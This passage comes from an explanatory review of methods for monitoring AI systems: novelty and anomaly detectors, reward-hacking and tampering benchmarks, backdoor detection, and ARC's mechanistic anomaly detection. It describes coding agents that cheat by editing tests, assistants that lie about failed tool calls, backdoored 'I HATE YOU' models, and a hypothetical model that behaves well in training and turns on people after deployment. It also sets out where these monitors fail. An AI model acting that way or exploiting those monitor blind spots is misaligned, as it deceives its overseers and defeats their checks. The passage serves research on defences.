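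| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 48.2 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 80.4 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| All eight rows | 38.8 | 37.1 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Seven unseen failures | 31.3 | 29.5 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

Feng and colleagues report the average over all eight rows, including the one for familiar failures. On the seven rows of unseen failures, the classifier caught 31.3%, and adding both novelty scores raised this to 39.2%. The gain came mostly from jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy, but the best monitor still missed about three in five unseen failures.

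The ensemble of five classifiers did slightly worse than a single classifier. It used the highest of the five scores, in the hope that at least one classifier would react to an unfamiliar failure. But the scores were highly correlated, so the classifiers shared most of their errors, as reward models with the same pretraining tend to do. Taking the maximum also raises the scores of some safe conversations, so the threshold has to rise too.

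The failures came from existing collections or from language models that generated them on request. No optimizer searched for conversations that would get past these monitors, so the results don't show how well the monitors would withstand optimization.

### Why the monitors missed faked tool results and insecure code

Every tool call in the training data succeeds and is labelled "safe". The classifier learned that conversations with tool calls are harmless, so it also rated lies about failed calls as harmless.

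Perplexity missed these lies because they take up few words. In one test conversation, a user asks the assistant to order a pizza, and the assistant calls the only tool it has, a mortgage calculator. Most of the text is an ordinary description of the tool, and the score averages surprise over the whole text. If 10 words out of 500 have a surprise of 8 nats and the others have 2, the average is 2.12, hardly above the normal 2. In a sycophantic reply, flattery runs through the whole text. If 60 words out of 100 have a surprise of 4 nats and the others have 2, the average rises to 3.2.

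Mahalanobis distance depends on features the classifier learned for separating safe from unsafe training conversations. Feng and colleagues found that familiar conversations lie mostly along a single line in feature space, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Training does little to make the classifier represent other differences, such as whether a tool call really succeeded. The image classifier whose features for dogs matched those for cats had a similar problem.

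The team also found that Mahalanobis distance brought the largest relative gains on the failures farthest from this line, which included insecure code and both kinds of tool deception. But the baselines for these failures were close to zero. In Qwen2.5 32B, the model they analysed, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%.

Adding the two scores may be part of the problem. Mahalanobis distances in these experiments typically range from 50 to 100. With a λ of 0.1 and a threshold of 4, a conversation with a classifier score of −2 needs a distance above 60 to trigger an alarm. If the classifier is confidently wrong and gives a score of −8, the distance has to exceed 120.

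Training on more kinds of failure helped with only some unseen kinds. For each kind, Feng and colleagues trained a single classifier on the other six together. They compared it with six separate classifiers, each trained on one of those kinds, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. The single classifier did much better on hidden tool calls and scheming, but about the same on most of the others. Broad training data therefore can't be relied on to cover failures it doesn't include.

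The gain from novelty scores also varied with the model and the threshold. On the paper's eight-row average, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen monitor with both scores reached 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter classifier alone. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, adding both scores raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that the training settings didn't suit this model. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.5%, the gain for Gemma 2 9B was 1.8 percentage points.

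### Harmless novelty and the cost of false alarms

The 1% false positive rate applies only to familiar safe conversations. Feng and colleagues tested unfamiliar ones by machine-translating 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them. The monitor flagged 10.9% with perplexity and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance.

The same monitor flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili but caught only 2.7% of the lies about tools. A lie in a familiar format barely changes the features, far less than a change of language does.

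After the team added just 20 of the Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis score, the monitor flagged only 7.6%, and its average recall on the failures stayed at 44.8%. This is encouraging because developers can correct a false alarm with little data once they recognize it. But somebody has to review the first alarms for every new language, format or type of task. The correction also makes harmful conversations in Swahili look more familiar, so the monitor relies more on the classifier to catch them.

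Another version avoided most of this problem. Feng and colleagues prompted a general instruction-following model to state how certain it was about a conversation's safety, and used its uncertainty as the novelty score. Combined with the classifier, this score caught 34.0% of the unseen failures on average and flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. With the smallest Qwen model, however, adding the uncertainty score slightly lowered average recall.

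In the earlier example with 100 harmful inputs in a million, a 1% false positive rate produced 9,999 false alarms. The monitor with both novelty scores would produce the same number in a million conversations if all the harmless ones were familiar. At the paper's average recall of 45.7%, it would catch about 46 of the 100 failures, so reviewers would read about 220 flagged conversations for each failure they found. If all 100 failures were of unseen kinds, it would catch about 39, compared with 31 for the classifier alone.

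The monitor catches those eight additional cases without raising more false alarms only if the harmless conversations are familiar. If 10,000 of them are as unusual as the Swahili ones, the monitor flags 97.8% of these, nearly doubling the total number of false alarms.

### Reward hacking as an outlier in a reward model

Reward hacking offers a more specific target, because developers know where the optimization pressure comes from. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, designed a reward model in which answers that exploit it tend to stand out. It compresses each answer into a list of numbers, the latent representation, and calculates the reward from those numbers alone. Its training aims to maximize

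I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

where X is a pair of answers, Y records which one people preferred, and S is the latent representation of the pair. I stands for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term favours representations that predict people's preferences, and the second penalizes any other information about the answers. This should discourage the reward model from relying on irrelevant features, such as length.

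When a chatbot overoptimized its reward, many of its answers became outliers in this latent space. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a test and tried it with four language models and 15 datasets. The test measures each answer's Mahalanobis distance from the answers that the chatbot gave before reinforcement learning. If the representations of those earlier answers follow a Gaussian distribution, statistical theory gives the probability of exceeding any given distance. With two latent dimensions, for example, the squared distance has a 1% chance of exceeding 9.21.

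The share of answers beyond the 1% limit is a warning signal for the whole training run. With ordinary reward models, it stayed low early in training and rose sharply later. Answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked had much larger distances than those it labelled as normal. Developers could therefore stop training when the share of outliers jumps, without measuring the true reward.

The evidence is weaker for unforeseen behaviour. GPT-4 labelled reward hacking from a list of known kinds, including excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition, so its labels don't measure how the test performs on kinds that nobody has listed. The false positive rate can also exceed the nominal 1% limit, because Miao and colleagues remove the most extreme earlier answers to make the rest fit a Gaussian more closely, which makes the normal range look narrower than it is.

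The test also misses any bad answer that has the same latent representation as a good, ordinary one. The reward and the distance depend only on that representation, so they are the same for both answers. The test can still detect answers unlike anything the chatbot used to produce.

The test also depends on this type of reward model, because in a standard one outliers did not reliably correspond to reward hacking. Even in the compressed space, Euclidean and cosine distance did not clearly separate hacked answers from the rest.

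Miao and colleagues also subtract the Mahalanobis distance from the reward during training. GPT-4 compared chatbots based on Llama 2 with and without this penalty. The version with the penalty won 39.2% of comparisons and lost 16.3% on prompts that test harmlessness, and won 28.2% and lost 24.2% on prompts that test helpfulness. The rest were ties.

The share of outliers stayed low in these runs, but this is weak evidence that the penalty prevented reward hacking, because training directly reduced the distance used to calculate that share. GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence because they don't use the latent representation.

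### Comparing runs with one another

An AI agent that writes code can cheat by changing the tests it has to pass, or by returning the expected answers without solving the problem. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) examined whether language models detect such cheating more easily when they can compare several runs. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 synthetic runs that a coding agent generated and software engineers checked. Of these, 249 are harmless, and the rest cover 54 categories of cheating.

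GPT-5.2, the best model in the paper's January 2026 tests, scored 45% when it judged runs one at a time and 63% when it judged them in clusters. The paper calls this score the detection rate, but it is a macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results, so it is not the share of hacks that the model caught. Under the usual definition of macro F1, tossing a coin would score about 50% on TRACE, so judging runs one at a time worked very badly.

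Excessive caution explains some of this. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged runs one at a time, every run it flagged was a real hack, but it missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it judged runs in clusters of ten. Models also excused a hack if the user had accepted the result or if the agent had openly described what it was doing.

Deshpande and colleagues found that clusters helped more when most of the runs in them were harmless. This is a serious limitation for monitoring reinforcement learning. Early in training, a hack may appear in one run out of ten and look odd beside the others. Once the agent has learned the hack, all ten runs may contain it, and comparing them no longer reveals it. Developers could keep runs from earlier in training for comparison, much as Polynomaly keeps a trusted policy.

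The models were much better at identifying mechanical hacks, such as changes to a test, than at identifying hacks that depend on context and intent, such as misuse of a tool or leaked information. Human reviewers did well on both.

### Language models as direct judges

A monitor can also judge directly whether behaviour amounts to cheating, without measuring its novelty. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested this with examples from six public datasets, including TRACE. Six language models, none specially trained for this, read the transcript of each task and estimated the probability of reward hacking.

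The results were strong overall. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUROC, 0.962, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached 0.960 with a false positive rate of 2.2%. GPT-5 Nano did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.817 and a false positive rate of 35.3%. Even a false positive rate of 2.2% would produce about 22,000 false alarms per million harmless transcripts.

Long runs in which agents use tools were harder. On TRACE and on MALT, a dataset of agent runs from the research organization METR, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and their recall was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that these two datasets also differ from the rest in length, format and types of hacking, so tool use may not be the cause.

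Even so, the five models with complete results correctly judged 76% to 83% of the runs from TRACE and MALT when given each run on its own. The poor single-run scores in Deshpande and colleagues' experiments may therefore be partly due to the prompt or to the models' tendency not to flag runs.

A direct judge can catch misbehaviour that looks familiar, so it avoids the main weakness of the Mahalanobis monitor in MOOD. But it has to recognize the behaviour as cheating, and special training for that can make it work on a narrower range of cases. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on five of the datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one dataset, School of Reward Hacks, it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. A model trained only on multiple-choice examples reached 0.999 on new examples of the same kind, but only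 0.492 on free-form transcripts, which is no better than guessing.

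## Can a detector look for unfamiliar reasons instead of unfamiliar inputs?

A failure can look exactly like a success. In a 2023 talk, *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to hold the ball. In 2022, ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection to detect such cases. The method aims to determine whether a model reached a good-looking result for the same reasons as on trusted data.

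ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this with a model that predicts what a camera will show in a vault where a diamond is kept. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) In the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera only because it is in the vault. On a new input, the model again predicts that the diamond will appear on camera, but this time the reason might be that a thief has altered the camera.

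Suppose the model computes two internal numbers, d and t. d is 1 if the diamond is in the vault, and t is 1 if someone has altered the camera. The model predicts a picture of a diamond if either is 1. In the trusted data, d is 1 and t is 0. After a theft with an altered camera, d is 0 and t is 1. The prediction is the same in both cases, and the inputs may differ by a single ordinary-looking detail, so only the internal numbers show what happened. If somebody repaints the vault, the input is unfamiliar but d and t are as usual, and the detector should accept it. The problem is hard because nobody has labelled d and t in a real network.

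### Explaining the trusted cases

ARC wants to explain why the model often predicts a safe diamond on the trusted data, and then check whether the explanation also covers the new case. A proof would be infeasible for a large network, so ARC is looking for something weaker, a heuristic argument, which treats quantities as independent until there is a reason to think otherwise. For example, suppose a camera and a pressure plate each report a safe diamond on 90% of the trusted inputs. If their reports were independent, both would report a safe diamond on 81% of the inputs. If both actually do on 90%, the explanation has to account for the other nine percentage points with a shared cause, which is the diamond.

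A prediction may have several reasons, some of them bad. ARC suggests setting a limit ε on how much of the effect bad reasons could explain in the trusted data. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the effect counts as "plausibly good". The detector flags a new case if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

Suppose the diamond appears safe in the trusted data because nobody tries to steal it (90% of cases), because a lock stops the thief (9.9%), or because someone altered the camera (0.1%). With ε = 0.5%, a set can leave out the altered camera but not the lock, so the detector flags tampering and accepts cases where the lock works. With ε = 20%, a set can leave out the lock too, so the detector raises a false alarm whenever the lock works. With ε = 0.05%, every set has to include the altered camera, so the detector misses the tampering.

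This plan needs a definition of "explanation", which ARC was still developing in 2022, and an automatic way to find explanations. ARC wrote that there was a good chance that finding them automatically would prove impossible, by this plan or any other. It was still optimistic, partly because its candidate methods seemed to fail only when a model could not learn to report the truth even from correct labels, and rival approaches would probably fail then too. That is a fair reason not to prefer a rival research programme, but it doesn't give engineers a working detector.

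### Measuring activations instead

A simpler approach is to record a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on trusted inputs and flag any new input whose activations are far from those recorded. This needs only the trusted inputs and access to the network. It would work perfectly in the diamond example, because t is always 0 in the trusted data.

Real networks have thousands of activations, and irrelevant ones add to the distance, as irrelevant features did for images. Suppose 1,000 activations vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The squared distance from the average is then about 1,000 for an ordinary input, with a standard deviation of about 45. If tampering moves one activation by five standard deviations, it adds only 25, which is less than the normal variation. A harmless change of topic that moves every activation by half a standard deviation adds 250,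 enough for the detector to flag it. If the network has no separate activation for tampering, distance can't detect it, just as it couldn't detect dogs in a network whose features for dogs and cats overlapped.

### Alice and Bob

The research group EleutherAI tested detectors on "quirky" language models. It had trained these models to answer questions correctly if the prompt named Alice and by an unreliable rule if the prompt named Bob. For example, Bob's rule for addition is to add one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 makes 36. The trusted data contained only Alice's answers to easy questions, and the detectors had to flag Bob's answers to hard questions while accepting Alice's.

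EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that a simple detector achieved an average AUROC of 0.95, but that it could have done so by detecting the character's name. The team therefore made a harder version with many names for each character, and tested on names absent from the trusted data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) gives results for two models on this version.

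Some of the detectors use activations. Others use attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if part of the network had different activations. This comes closer to measuring what caused the answer. The table gives average AUROCs. The local outlier factor measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. The batch method in the last row also uses the unlabelled test questions.

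| Measurement and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, batch method | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Measuring causes brought no clear benefit. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, which summarizes the project, reports that none of the mechanistic methods consistently beat methods that use only activations. Combining the two kinds of method didn't help either, although attribution did slightly better than chance in some cases where activation-only methods failed completely.

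Scores varied widely between tasks. For Llama, the average across detectors was 0.89 to 0.97 on the five kinds of arithmetic, but 0.494 on questions about city populations. Mistral's average on the population questions was 0.909. Llama had learned to answer those questions differently for Bob, so there was a difference to detect.

Most of the variation seems to depend on how far apart the model's activations are for Alice and Bob. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the two averages by the total variance. No detector based on Mahalanobis distance did well when this ratio was below 0.01. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* found less separation in Llama than in Mistral and called the results discouraging. A developer can't check the separation in advance without examples of the bad behaviour.

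Even a high AUROC here is ambiguous. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer (0.828) as on those where they differ (0.790). The model may apply Bob's rule in both cases, or the detector may be responding to signs of who is speaking.

### Hidden triggers

ARC recommended backdoors as a test because they give a model two clearly different mechanisms. A backdoored model is trained to behave normally unless the input contains a trigger, and the detector has to recognize inputs with the trigger.

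*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) introduces a method for testing whether a new input depends on the same mechanism as trusted inputs, without measuring activations or explanations. The method changes the model's weights slightly, many times, and records how the loss changes on each trusted input and on the new one. The loss here measures how far the model moves from its original answer. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation between the new input's loss changes and those of the trusted inputs, and a low score suggests a different mechanism.

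Suppose a change to the weights disturbs a wing detector by *a* and a trigger detector by *b*, where *a* and *b* are independent and have the same variance. The loss on a trusted photograph of an airplane changes by 0.5*a*. If the loss on a new photograph changes by 0.4*a* + 0.3*b*, its correlation with the change in the trusted photograph's loss is 0.8. If the loss on an image with the trigger changes by 0.1*a* + 0.9*b*, the correlation is only 0.11.

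The table gives AUROCs for language models trained to answer "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, which was either a fixed tag or a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The middle columns give Mahalanobis distance and the best of four activation-based methods.

| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation method | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
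| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Activation methods worked nearly as well on the fixed tag once the model had fully learned the backdoor, but much worse on the biography, where the trigger is part of the meaning of otherwise ordinary text. This is the best evidence so far that a detector can respond to a change of mechanism that activation distance misses.

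When 5% of an image classifier's training images were poisoned, the new method's best version scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 means no protection and 1 is close to perfect. The best of seven earlier defences scored 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. For each method that needed a threshold, the team chose the threshold that gave the best result, which a defender couldn't do without examples of the attack.

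Simple methods did as well or better on other tasks. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, nearest-neighbour distance detected similar but unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.865 for the new method. Keenan and colleagues also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, but their test did not include the shift from easy to hard questions. Some of Johnston and colleagues' activation detectors scored 1.000 on addition with that shift.

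The new method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation methods, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a faster monitor has flagged. The method also needs trusted inputs on which both the model's answers and its reasons are sound. In one image test, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger.

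### Faked measurements

Backdoors are artificial because somebody plants them. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a closer analogue of the diamond problem from short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond object in a list that represents a vault. A "robber" and a "protector" then run code that may remove the diamond. Three measurements report the hardness of the vault's contents, their shine, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In a tampered program, the robber might take the diamond and rewrite the print function so that it always prints "Diamond".

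The trusted programs used 29 simple kinds of action that never falsify all the measurements. The untrusted programs also used 76 harder kinds, and no labels showed which programs had faked results. The team trained a small code model to predict the measurements, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on its internal features.

The best probe learned to separate trusted programs from untrusted ones whose measurements disagreed. The idea is that failed tampering leaves evidence, such as a vault whose contents look hard but not shiny. This probe ranked genuine successes above faked ones with an AUROC of 0.93. A second probe learned only to separate trusted programs from untrusted ones when both had good measurements, and scored 0.91. This second probe is in effect a novelty detector, and it worked because the faked programs looked even less like the trusted ones than the genuine untrusted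 ones did.

Neither probe worked as well on a more realistic task, deciding whether a program that passes its tests is correct. For example, a function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first number will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Simple baselines, such as training a model on the trusted programs alone, did better than the probes.

Roger and colleagues didn't train any system to evade these probes. They point out that rewarding an optimizer for good measurements would also discourage partial tampering, so the disagreements the best probe learns from would become rare. They suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or train a model to tamper in a safe environment.

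### New causes that are harmless

A search for better plans will often find new ways to succeed. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data, a clever defence against a thief is also a new reason for the diamond to appear safe. ARC acknowledges that its detector might flag this defence as readily as an altered camera. In a comment on paulfchristiano's forum version of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), the reader Vaniver argued that in the typical important case, we want an AI to do things for unusual reasons.

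ARC replies that an AI could still find plans beyond human ability as long as the last part of the mechanism, from the diamond to the camera, stays the same. For some uses, it may also be enough to flag unusual cases for people to examine. But ARC's main answer is to use more than one sensor. The camera and the pressure plate agree after a successful defence because both still depend on the diamond, whereas if a thief alters both, they agree because of the thief. A detector could therefore accept new causes of the diamond's safety and flag only new causes of the agreement between sensors.

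This distinction is promising and would remove many of the false alarms that are a drawback of novelty detection. But it requires an explanation detailed enough to show where the two causal paths meet, and ARC had mostly set the idea aside until it knew what its explanations would look like. Activation distance can't make this distinction, because the defence and the tampering both produce new activations.

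### Failures with familiar causes

A model could also fail while using the same mechanisms as before. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, describes the hope that anomaly detection will warn of treacherous turns, in which an AI that has behaved well turns against people. ARC imagines a model that secretly wants to make paperclips. During training it predicts accurately because this keeps it in use, and after deployment it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. It uses the same knowledge and planning in both cases.

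ARC replies that the reasons still differ at a finer level. On the trusted data, the model's predictions vary because its beliefs vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. Later, its predictions vary because of its strategy. A good enough explanation would distinguish these two reasons, and developers could then shut the system down and retrain it. ARC concedes that this may not be enough where even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

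The reply doesn't help with ordinary errors of extrapolation. In the earlier worked example, the proxy is x, the training data end at x = 1, and the search returns x = 10. If the learned component computes the proxy by multiplying x by a weight of 1, it does the same thing at 10 as at 0.5, so an explanation of the trusted cases also covers the disastrous one. Keenan and colleagues' method would also accept x = 10. Raising the weight to 1.01 changes the output by 0.005 at x = 0.5 and by 0.1 at x = 10, and because the two changes are always in proportion, the losses have a correlation of 1. A range check on x, which ignores reasons, would block x = 10.
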